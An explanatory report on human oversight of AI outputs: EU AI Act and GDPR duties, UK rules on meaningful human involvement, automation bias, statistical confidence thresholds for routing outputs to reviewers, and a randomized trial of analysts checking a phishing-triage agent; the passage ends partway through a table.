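- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
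- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The list doesn't require a person to approve each output. For some uses, an analyst who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough, since the measures have to fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless the system is used for policing or border control and the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

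Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions, and the Act only requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that providers are the wrong place to put this burden, because the bias also comes from working conditions they don't control. Awareness is also a weak remedy, as Skitka's experiment showed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on the bias, but those standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Companies therefore have no official benchmark for effective oversight.

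The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

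None of these duties applies yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, which *LAAF* still gives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the duties, partly because the standards were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 111(2) largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly.

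Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This related duty applies now and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments softened it from a duty to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

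Guidelines from the European data protection authorities treat a decision as human only if someone with the authority and competence to change it considers all the relevant data. Just signing the decision or routinely applying the machine's result is not enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

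The judgment matters to anyone who buys risk scores. Suppose a vendor's model rates job applicants as security risks, and a personnel officer rejects nearly everyone rated "high". The officer signs every rejection, but in law the vendor may already have made the decision. The European Commission describes a very similar background check in its draft examples for employment. The process formally includes human review, but the score heavily influences who advances, and an employer may exclude applicants rated "high risk" before anyone reviews their files. The Commission also classes that system as high-risk under the AI Act. It remains unclear how much reliance counts as "strong", so a company that rejects 60% of the applicants rated "high" can't be sure whether the vendor's score legally counts as the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone relying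 on its details should check the current text.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

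Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation may now make most significant decisions this way if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. UK law therefore no longer requires a person to be involved in making many ordinary decisions, but one must be available afterwards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

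The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision, and lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. According to legal commentary published by Chambers, the person must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Under that reading, an analyst who reviews yesterday's automatic suspensions provides a safeguard but was not involved in the decisions.

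The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* as draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. In the draft impact assessment that followed in May, the ICO reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An approval button that nobody ever uses to reject anything would seem to pass that test, though it probably would not pass the ordinary one.

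### Two examples from security work

One example is the company whose model sorts reported emails into "harmless" and "malicious". The Commission's draft guidelines place systems used solely for cybersecurity outside the critical infrastructure category, and one of their examples is a system that detects suspicious email addresses. Even a tool that watches an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions is out of scope, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. Article 22 is unlikely to apply either, because marking an invoice as harmless rarely has a significant effect on anyone's life. These laws therefore leave the company free to close such reports automatically, although a contract or an industry rule may still require a check.

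Now suppose the company buys a second tool, which reads employees' log-ins, downloads and messages and scores how likely each person is to break company rules. If the score passes a threshold, the system suspends the employee without pay. Monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour is a high-risk use under Annex III, and the draft guidelines specifically mention employee risk profiling. Because the tool profiles people, the exemption for minor tasks does not apply. Article 22 already applies too, because losing pay is a significant effect and nobody took part in the decision. For people working through online platforms, a separate EU directive requires a human being to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account.

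Many security tools lie between these examples. The draft guidelines exclude systems that a company uses only to protect its property and assets, so a tool that locks an account when it detects a mass download may be outside Annex III. If a manager starts to use the same alerts in performance reviews, that exclusion no longer applies. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. A security team could cause this just by sending the personnel department a weekly list of names.

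A company should write down why it believes the rules do or do not cover each system. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that most teams have opinions about classification but few have a written policy or an approved decision.

Organisations not covered by these duties can use the structure of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework recommends that organisations define people's roles in working with and overseeing AI, and that they assess and document how the oversight works. It sets no minimum standard for a reviewer's performance.

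### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, for two reasons. First, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and training or explanations do not reliably fix this. Second, the policies legitimise algorithms that governments might otherwise have rejected. A government worried about an algorithm's errors permits its use on the condition that someone oversees it. The oversight doesn't work, so the errors remain, but the agency can now present the system as safe. Both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility more easily.

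In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the ZEW research institute likewise says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

Defenders of the rules can reply that a duty to provide competence, time and authority is much more specific than a duty to "have a human in the loop", and that an auditor can check it by reading the training records, asking what happened the last time a reviewer rejected an output, and comparing the workload with the hours available. If one analyst approves 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift, each gets an average of at most 72 seconds, so the auditor can tell from the workload alone that the analyst didn't have time to read ten-page vulnerability reports. Article 26 names competence, training and authority but not time, although "necessary support" could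 reasonably include it.

This reply deals with the worst cases, in which the reviewer had no chance of catching errors. It doesn't fully answer Green, because confirming that a reviewer has good working conditions doesn't show that the reviewer catches errors, and even attentive reviewers miss many. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. A regulator could argue that this means measuring the share of errors reviewers catch, but neither article explicitly requires that. Companies may also do less than the law requires. IAPP reports that teams asked to document oversight point to an organisation chart.

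Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using the algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show with evidence that people can oversee it. The public could then review the case. This process would be excessive for sorting suspicious emails, but it is sensible to require evidence beforehand from any company that plans to rely on a reviewer. Such evidence is also easier to produce than it may seem, since a few hundred outputs with known answers would be a good start.

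### The moral crumple zone

When oversight of an automated system fails, the blame usually falls on the nearest human operator, who had little real control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

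One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed whether the system had sent a signal to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

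A SOC can easily put an analyst in the same position. The analyst has 72 seconds, a screen showing the verdict "harmless" and a queue that a manager expects to be empty by evening. After a breach, the company finds the analyst's name on the approval. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining that reviewer. The duty about automation bias could even make discipline more likely, since a company that has warned its analysts about the bias can more easily blame one who shows it.

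An analyst who had the log, an hour to read it and the authority to reject the output, but approved the output unread, bears real responsibility. Other reviewers are crumple zones, meaning they take the blame for failures they had little control over. To tell the two cases apart after an incident, an investigator needs to know what the reviewer could see and do at the time.

### What a record of review must contain

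*LAAF* distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, which questions the evidence and the reasoning. Most approval logs leave out the facts needed to tell the two apart. In its review of 122 studies, *LAAF* found that writers often invoke human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Similarly, a log entry such as "approved, J. Smith, 14:02" names the reviewer but omits the evidence and the authority to overrule.

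The logs that deployers must keep under Article 26 don't fill the gap by themselves. They are the logs that the AI system generates automatically, and they may contain nothing about the reviewer's reasoning. No provision discussed here prescribes the contents of a review record, but to show that a review was substantive, it would need to include:

- the output exactly as the reviewer saw it, with the version of the model and the instructions it received
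- the reviewer's name, role and relevant training, and whether they could reject the output on their own authority
- the evidence they consulted besides the output, such as the original email, the source code or the text of the regulation
- when they opened the case and when they decided it
- their decision and the reason for it, including the reason for accepting an output that called for judgement
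- what happened next, especially whether a rejection actually stopped or reversed the action.

For the invoice email, the reason could be one line, such as "Supplier dropped in spring after dispute; confirmed with accounts." Unlike "Looks fine", this shows that the analyst used information from outside the output, and another person can check it. Writing a reason for every routine acceptance would be slow, and analysts would soon start copying phrases, so a company might require one only for overrides, serious cases and a random sample of acceptances.

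An organisation should also keep summary figures, such as how many outputs each reviewer checks per shift and what share they change. A reviewer who changes nothing in a month may be approving outputs without reading them, or the model may have made no mistakes, and the figures alone can't show which.

Records of this kind describe the reviewer's behaviour as well as the model's, which can bring the company back under the AI Act. If the company has a model read the log and score its analysts on speed and diligence, it is using AI to evaluate workers' performance, which is itself a high-risk use under Annex III. A plain log of decisions, without such scoring, is not an AI system.

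## Choosing which outputs go to a person

Where the law leaves the choice open, an organisation has to decide which outputs a person will read. A routing rule makes that choice in advance. It lets some outputs take effect automatically and escalates the others to a person. The organisation can divide outputs by their stakes, the model's verdict, the model's confidence or disagreement between models, or it can divide them at random. Each rule misses different errors, so combining several usually makes sense.

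### Ways to divide the outputs

#### Stakes and reversibility

Aalto University's course text suggests asking how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, whether the task needs expert judgement or accountability, and whether the output affects a person's rights, safety or opportunities. A company can answer these questions before the system produces anything, and the answers don't depend on the model's confidence. Darapaneni and colleagues would put a person in the loop only above a set value or where an output affects vulnerable people. People would monitor the rest or review totals.

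The stakes don't indicate which outputs are wrong, though. If 99 in 100 high-stakes outputs are correct, the reviewer reads 99 good ones for every bad one and is likely to develop approval fatigue. Letting the model sort outputs by stakes adds another risk, because a model that mistakes a fraudulent invoice for a newsletter will also rate it as low-stakes. It is safer to sort by facts that ordinary software can check, such as the amount of a payment or the type of command.

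#### The model's verdict

A company can have people review only the outputs with one verdict and accept the rest unchecked. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, checking the 140 marked "malicious" takes about a sixth of the work of checking the 860 marked "harmless". The reviewer would correct 68 false alarms but could not find the five attacks the model missed, because the model marked them "harmless". The reviewer would also wrongly clear four real attacks, so missed attacks would rise from five to nine. A company should therefore check the verdict whose errors do more harm, even if that means reviewing more outputs.

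#### The model's confidence

A confidence score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that estimates how likely an output is to be right. It can come from the probability the model assigns to its answer, from asking the model to rate its confidence, or from running the model several times and measuring how often the answers agree. If low-scoring outputs go to a person, a good score concentrates the errors in that group.

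The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the number it gives can be nearly useless. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. When a correct verdict was compared with an incorrect one, GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was higher for the correct verdict only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Using the probability the model assigned to its answer instead gave 64% on one dataset and 73% on another. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to measure this on its own outputs.

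#### Disagreement between models

Another option is to run a second model and send the output to a person whenever the two disagree. This works badly if the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

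Disagreement among models is more useful for deciding which questions to send to a person than for choosing an answer by vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, some model had the correct answer about nine-tenths of the time. Escalating every question on which the models disagreed would catch most of the majority's errors, but people would probably also have to review many questions that the majority got right.

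Comparing outputs gives much weaker protection with only two models, especially closely related ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A second model should therefore come from a different company, and its agreement is only weak evidence that an output is right. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) uses both disagreement and confidence to decide which outputs to escalate.

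#### Random sampling

A random sample can reveal errors that nobody predicted and gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. But reviewing 2% of outputs catches about 2% of the errors at best, so sampling is more useful for measuring errors than for stopping them.

### Four sample outputs

The table applies these rules together. Stakes come first, because high confidence is no reason to skip review of something that nobody can undo.

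| Output | If it is wrong | Signals | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" verdict on a reported newsletter | Little harm; an analyst can reopen the case | Confidence 0.97; second model agrees | Accept automatically, with a chance of random review |
| "Harmless" verdict on an invoice with new bank details | The company may lose the payment | Confidence 0.98; second model agrees | A person reviews it before the email returns to the inbox |
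| Agent's command to delete old backups | Permanent loss of data | Confidence 0.99 | A person approves it before it runs |
| Claim that quarterly access reviews meet a rule demanding "regular" ones | An auditor may find the gap months later | Confidence 0.93; second model disagrees | A person checks this requirement, not the whole mapping |

### Setting a confidence threshold

For outputs that the stakes don't already send to a person, the company needs to know how much confidence is enough. The method in *Trust or Escalate* answers this with a statistical test. In the original version, a cheap model passes cases it is unsure about to a stronger one, and the system gives no verdict if the strongest model is also unsure. A company can send those remaining cases to people. With a single model, the procedure is:

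1. **Choose the tolerance.** Suppose the company will accept errors in at most 3% of the outputs that nobody reviews, and wants to be 95% sure of meeting that limit.
2. **Label a calibration set.** Draw 1,000 recent outputs at random and have people mark each one right or wrong. Where competent people differ, use the majority view.
3. **Score each output.** Use the same confidence score as the live system will. Jung and colleagues' own score shows the model examples of several people's past choices, asks it to predict each person's verdict, and averages the probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy by more than half.
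4. **Test the strictest threshold first.** Count the outputs at or above it and the errors among them. Then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. **Loosen the threshold until the bound passes the tolerance.** Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound allows for the possibility that the sample contains unusually few errors by chance. If *n* outputs contain *k* errors, the bound is the highest error rate at which a sample of *n* would still have a 5% chance of containing *k* errors or fewer. The following example of the test uses invented numbers.

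| Threshold | Outputs at or above it | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 450 | 4 | 0.9% | 2.0% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% | Fail |

The company sets its threshold at 0.95, so it accepts 45% of outputs automatically and sends 55% to people. The threshold of 0.90 fails even though its observed error rate of 2% is below the tolerance, because a true rate slightly above 3% could easily have produced so few errors.

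Jung and colleagues measured how much this caution matters. They aimed for 90% agreement with people on which summary of a text was better, and ran the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. When they set GPT-4 Turbo's threshold by the observed error rate, agreement met the target in only 47.5% of runs. With the full method, it met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the 90% of runs the method was designed for. The full method still covered 55.7% of cases, compared with 57.7% for the simpler approach.

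Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the overall risk of choosing one that passed by luck at 5%. A company that instead tried fifty thresholds and took the loosest one that passed might well choose a lucky one. The method works best if errors become more common as confidence falls, an assumption that *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out. If errors cluster at high confidence instead, the test stops early and people review more than they need to. The first threshold must also cover enough outputs. With a 3% tolerance, a threshold that covers fewer than 99 outputs will fail even if all of them are correct.

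Selecting outputs this way can also turn a harmful review into a useful one. Suppose the model is wrong on 60 of the 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs. If the reviewer checks everything, 77 outputs end up wrong. If they check only the 550 low-confidence outputs, which contain 56 of the 60 errors, about 57 end up wrong. This optimistically assumes the reviewer does equally well on difficult cases. In Jung and colleagues' data, people agreed with each other less on the cases the system declined to judge.

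### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at most 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, provided that future outputs resemble the calibration set. It doesn't ensure that any particular output is right. Correctness here means agreement with the people who did the labelling, so if they all share a misconception, outputs that repeat it will be counted as correct.

An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 2% of the emails above the threshold are malicious. A model that labels every email above the threshold "harmless" has an error rate of 2%, within the tolerance, but misses every attack among them. A security team should therefore set a separate limit on the share of malicious emails that the system accepts as harmless. This takes more labelling, because with only 50 malicious emails in the calibration set, the upper bound on that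 share is 5.8% even when the system misses none of them.

A threshold may be safe on average across all alerts but unsafe for alerts about stolen passwords. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labelled outputs are needed to guarantee each category separately. With a 10% tolerance and a true error rate of 5%, a single category needs 179 accepted outputs to have an 80% chance of passing. Fifty categories need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the tolerance, each of the fifty needs 13,407. Most companies can't label that many, but they can test a few important categories separately and send outputs in rare categories to people.

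### Turning the share into reviewer hours

*Flow-by-Flow* defines the review load as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one takes to review. Suppose the company produces 2,000 outputs a week. People review 55% of them, or 1,100, which takes 110 hours at six minutes each. Labelling the calibration set took another 100 hours at the same pace, and the company will have to repeat that work from time to time.

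Suppose the reviewers have only 60 hours a week, enough for 600 outputs. If they try to read all 1,100, they will have a little over three minutes for each, about half the time a proper check needs, and the review is likely to become a formality. Lowering the threshold until only 600 outputs need review wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would have to accept 70% of outputs automatically, and accepting 60% has already failed the test.

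One remedy is a better confidence score. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, where a language model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They trained a small statistical model to predict the language model's errors from several signals, including its probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. For GPT-4o mini on text posts, 37% of verdicts went to a person when they used the best single signal, and 16% when they used the combination. Reviews and missed errors cost an estimated $132 with the single signal, slightly more than the $127 cost of trusting every verdict, and $38 with the combination.

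For one model on a set of videos, however, the combination cost $47, more than the $42 cost of trusting every verdict. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error they receive, so real savings would be smaller.

A company can also give the model a second attempt before involving a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model that is unsure whether an answer is correct searches the web and uses what it finds to judge again. Only the cases that remain uncertain go to a person. The same kind of statistical test can cover both attempts, but searching for the best pair of thresholds makes it more likely that a pair passes by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

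Reviewers can save time by checking only part of an output. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a model assesses several factors and a person reviews only those where human judgement would most improve the final prediction. In a risk assessment, for example, a person might review the estimated likelihood of an attack but not the list of affected computers.

If the queue is still too long, someone with the authority to accept the risk can raise the tolerance. A tolerance of 3.5% would allow the threshold of 0.90 and cut the review load to 80 hours. Otherwise the company has to hire reviewers, use the model for fewer tasks or let outputs wait, which is acceptable for a policy draft but dangerous for a report of an attack in progress.

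#### What to review first

When reviewers can't reach everything, the order matters. Ranking by the chance of error seems natural, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a fuller score:

review value = chance of error × fixability × severity ÷ review cost

An overstated conclusion might be 90% likely to be wrong but hard to correct from the available evidence. With Park and colleagues' values for fixability (0.09) and severity (2), it scores 0.16. A figure that is 50% likely to be wrong, but that a reviewer can replace from a table, scores 0.5, so the reviewer checks it first.

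They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and both ranking methods came close to that limit. But the full score selected about 102 errors that the evidence could correct, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone.

This ranking may suit an office assistant better than a SOC. More of the severe errors went unreviewed under the full score, including all the overstated claims in one run. The test also gives no credit for rejecting a wrong output that the reviewer can't repair, though in security rejection is often enough. A security team could instead define fixability as the chance that a reviewer can prevent the harm. The team would need to estimate its own values, because Park and colleagues chose theirs themselves and tested no human reviewers.

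Any such plan needs regular updating as the number of outputs grows. If a team starts with 20% more review hours than it needs and the number of outputs grows by 50% a year, it will have no spare hours left in a little over five months.

### When the kind of case changes

The guarantee depends on the assumption that new outputs are random draws from the same pool as the calibration set. A new model version, a rewritten prompt or a new kind of phishing email breaks this assumption. Attackers can also break it deliberately by trying messages until they find some that the model labels as harmless with high confidence.

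In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) used language models to classify network traffic, with a method that returns a set of possible labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. When Li calibrated the system on one dataset and used it on another, the set missed the right label every time, even where the model's top answer was right in as many as 78% of cases. The failure was visible because nearly all the sets were empty, but a system that sends cases with empty sets to a person would have sent almost all of them.

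Other changes are harder to notice. Priye and colleagues studied systems that sort users' requests by what the user wants. When 30% of requests were outside the system's scope, the accuracy of accepted outputs fell to 75.3%, against a target of 90%. Adjusting for the new mix fixed this, but left only 45.5% of requests handled automatically. If the requests look the same but the model is wrong more often, there is no new mix to adjust for, and only fresh labels help. Monitoring detected a small change of this kind only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

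Thresholds sometimes still work on material they weren't calibrated on. Jung and colleagues calibrated theirs on answers from one group of chatbots, tested them on answers from others, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. In *CARE* (2026), which controls omissions in medical summaries, thresholds set on one dataset and used on another stayed within the target in 19 of 20 cases, because they were cautious to begin with. A company can't know beforehand whether its threshold will still work, so *CARE* recommends recalibrating when the material changes.

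Recalibration needs a reasonable number of new labels. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that 25 examples from a new domain were too few to support a guarantee, even with a 10% tolerance and no errors. Until the labels are ready, the company can use a stricter threshold, as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does for unfamiliar inputs and after a monitoring alarm. For a completely new kind of case, sending everything to people is safer.

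### Confidently wrong outputs

Even a valid threshold lets some errors through. In the worked example, four of the 450 accepted outputs were wrong, and no reviewer would have seen them. Raising the threshold doesn't always remove such errors. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), only about 74% of the answers that two small open models gave with at least 95% confidence were right. Discarding the least confident 30% of those answers raised accuracy to just 79% for one model and 82% for the other. A calibration test would at least show that such a confidence score is too poor to use with a 3% tolerance.

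If reviewers see only the escalated outputs, this failure can stay hidden for months, because nobody checks whether the high-confidence outputs are still right. *AI Assurance* (2026) therefore recommends regularly reviewing a representative sample of all outputs, whatever their scores. In the example, checking 5% of the 900 outputs accepted each week means reviewing 45 outputs, which takes about four and a half hours. At the error rate seen in calibration, reviewers would find an error roughly every two and a half weeks. If they start finding three a week, the company should stop accepting outputs automatically until it has recalibrated.

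### What remains unsettled

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI into practice. It calls for "selective human oversight" instead of a general demand for a human in the loop, but finds no agreement on when to involve a person, which cases to review first, who should review them, how to settle disagreements or how to use the feedback.

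*Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) offers a partial answer, describing a system that writes medication instructions for patients. The system escalates text to a person if it fails an automatic check, contains safety-critical content or is highly uncertain, and supervisors monitor how often this happens. This avoids both reviewing every output and approving outputs on automatic scores alone. But someone still has to choose the thresholds, and the paper reports no user study. No statistical method can choose the tolerance either, because setting it at 3% is a decision about how much harm the company will accept.

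The best reviewer may depend on why the model is unsure. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that answer confidence barely distinguishes a wrong answer from an attempt to answer a question that has no valid answer. Bachar and colleagues' system therefore has the model report whether it lacks evidence or the policy doesn't cover the case. Senior reviewers get the cases that lack evidence, and gaps in the policy lead to policy changes. A compliance team could do the same, since a reviewer can't fix a rule that never defines a term such as "regular".

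Reviewers are likely to disagree because escalated cases tend to be difficult. Nirujan and colleagues note that technical teams may judge a system by its average performance, while business teams ask whether an individual result crosses a limit that matters to them. A company could let a senior reviewer decide or take a majority view, but either option adds to the hours each case needs.

Reviewers' feedback helps correct prompts and policies, but it can mislead a company that uses it to reset the threshold. The corrections come almost entirely from low-confidence outputs, so they contain little information about the outputs the system accepts. The random sample is a better source for recalibration, if the people who label it take more care than the weekly queue allows.

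## Checking security alerts and vulnerability reports

Sorting reported emails is one of the few security tasks on which researchers have tested both the model and the people who check it. Analysts look fairly closely at emails that a model labels malicious, but they tend to accept its label when it marks an email harmless. Reviewers of vulnerability reports can often test a report against the program itself, but they may receive more reports than they have time to test.

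### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft sells an agent that reads emails reported by employees and decides which are phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money). *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial in which 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft sorted reported emails with or without the agent. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

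Bono randomly selected 93 real emails from those that Microsoft employees had reported, and experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. To create a false negative, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "harmless" and attached a justification written for a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the justification for a genuine one. Bono created false positives in a similar way.

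Each analyst sorted 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent had wrongly cleared one malicious email and wrongly flagged one harmless email. Its **precision**, the share of flagged emails that really were malicious, was therefore 80% (four of five). Its **recall**, the share of malicious emails that it flagged, was also 80%. The analysts worked in three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no sign of the agent.
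- The aware group (56 people) saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the flagged emails first. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct.
- The blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, and didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

Bono measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall:

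F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, averaged 0.53 without the agent. With the agent, it rose to 0.93 if the agent was right about every email, as it had been on the original 93 emails, and to 0.77 if the agent had 80% precision and recall.

For both of the higher scores, Bono assumed that nobody reads the emails the agent clears, because the product closes them automatically. The scores combine the analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the agent, as a comparison with the agent working alone shows.

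| Who decides | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Agent that makes no errors, alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same agent, with analysts checking flagged emails | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Agent at 80% precision and recall, alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same agent, with analysts checking flagged emails | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Analysts clearly did better with the agent's help, but no better than the agent alone. When the agent made errors, analysts dismissed some of its false alarms but also some of the real threats it had caught. The 0.03 gap in F1 is too small to mean much, but the drop in recall from 0.80 to 0.70 matters to a team mainly concerned with missed attacks.

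Bono also reports that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent, or 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions. About 83% of that gain came from not having to read the cleared emails, and the rest came from seeing the verdicts and explanations. These figures depend on how long analysts spent on each email, and the paper gives those times in inconsistent units, so it is clearer that the agent helped than by how much.

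Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing, and the overall pattern did not change. Some of them may have answered carelessly just to collect the fee. An employer can't exclude its least careful reviewers after the fact, so an ordinary team might do somewhat worse.

### What the analysts did with each verdict

For the aware group, Bono also recorded decisions on the emails that the product would have closed, so we can see how people treat each kind of verdict.

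| Agent's verdict | What is counted | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Marked it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Marked it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | Marked it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | Marked it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts uncritically. The last two rows look very different. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for those who worked without it. Each person saw only one such email, so these figures represent roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

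The analysts showed automation bias only toward "harmless" verdicts. They could check a "malicious" verdict by looking for something specific, such as a false link, but a "harmless" verdict gave them nothing to look for. The trial can't establish that this is the cause, since the flagged emails also came first in the queue, when analysts were fresh. The blind group had the same order, so a comparison with that group on the planted false negatives would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports these rates only for the aware and control groups.

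Deferring to the verdicts led analysts to miss threats, but it also prevented many false alarms. Analysts wrongly marked 35% of these harmless emails as malicious without the verdicts and only 14% with them.

### Whether to read the emails the agent clears

Bono advises companies to close emails that the agent labels harmless without reading them, arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. This advice can be tested with the trial's rates. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 119 are malicious, close to the 11.88% that Bono gives for live operations. An agent with 80% precision and recall flags 119 emails, of which 95 are malicious. It clears the other 881, including 24 malicious ones. The company can treat those 881 emails in three ways.

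| Treatment of the 881 cleared emails | Threats recovered | Threats still missed | False alarms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unread | 0 | 24 | 0 |
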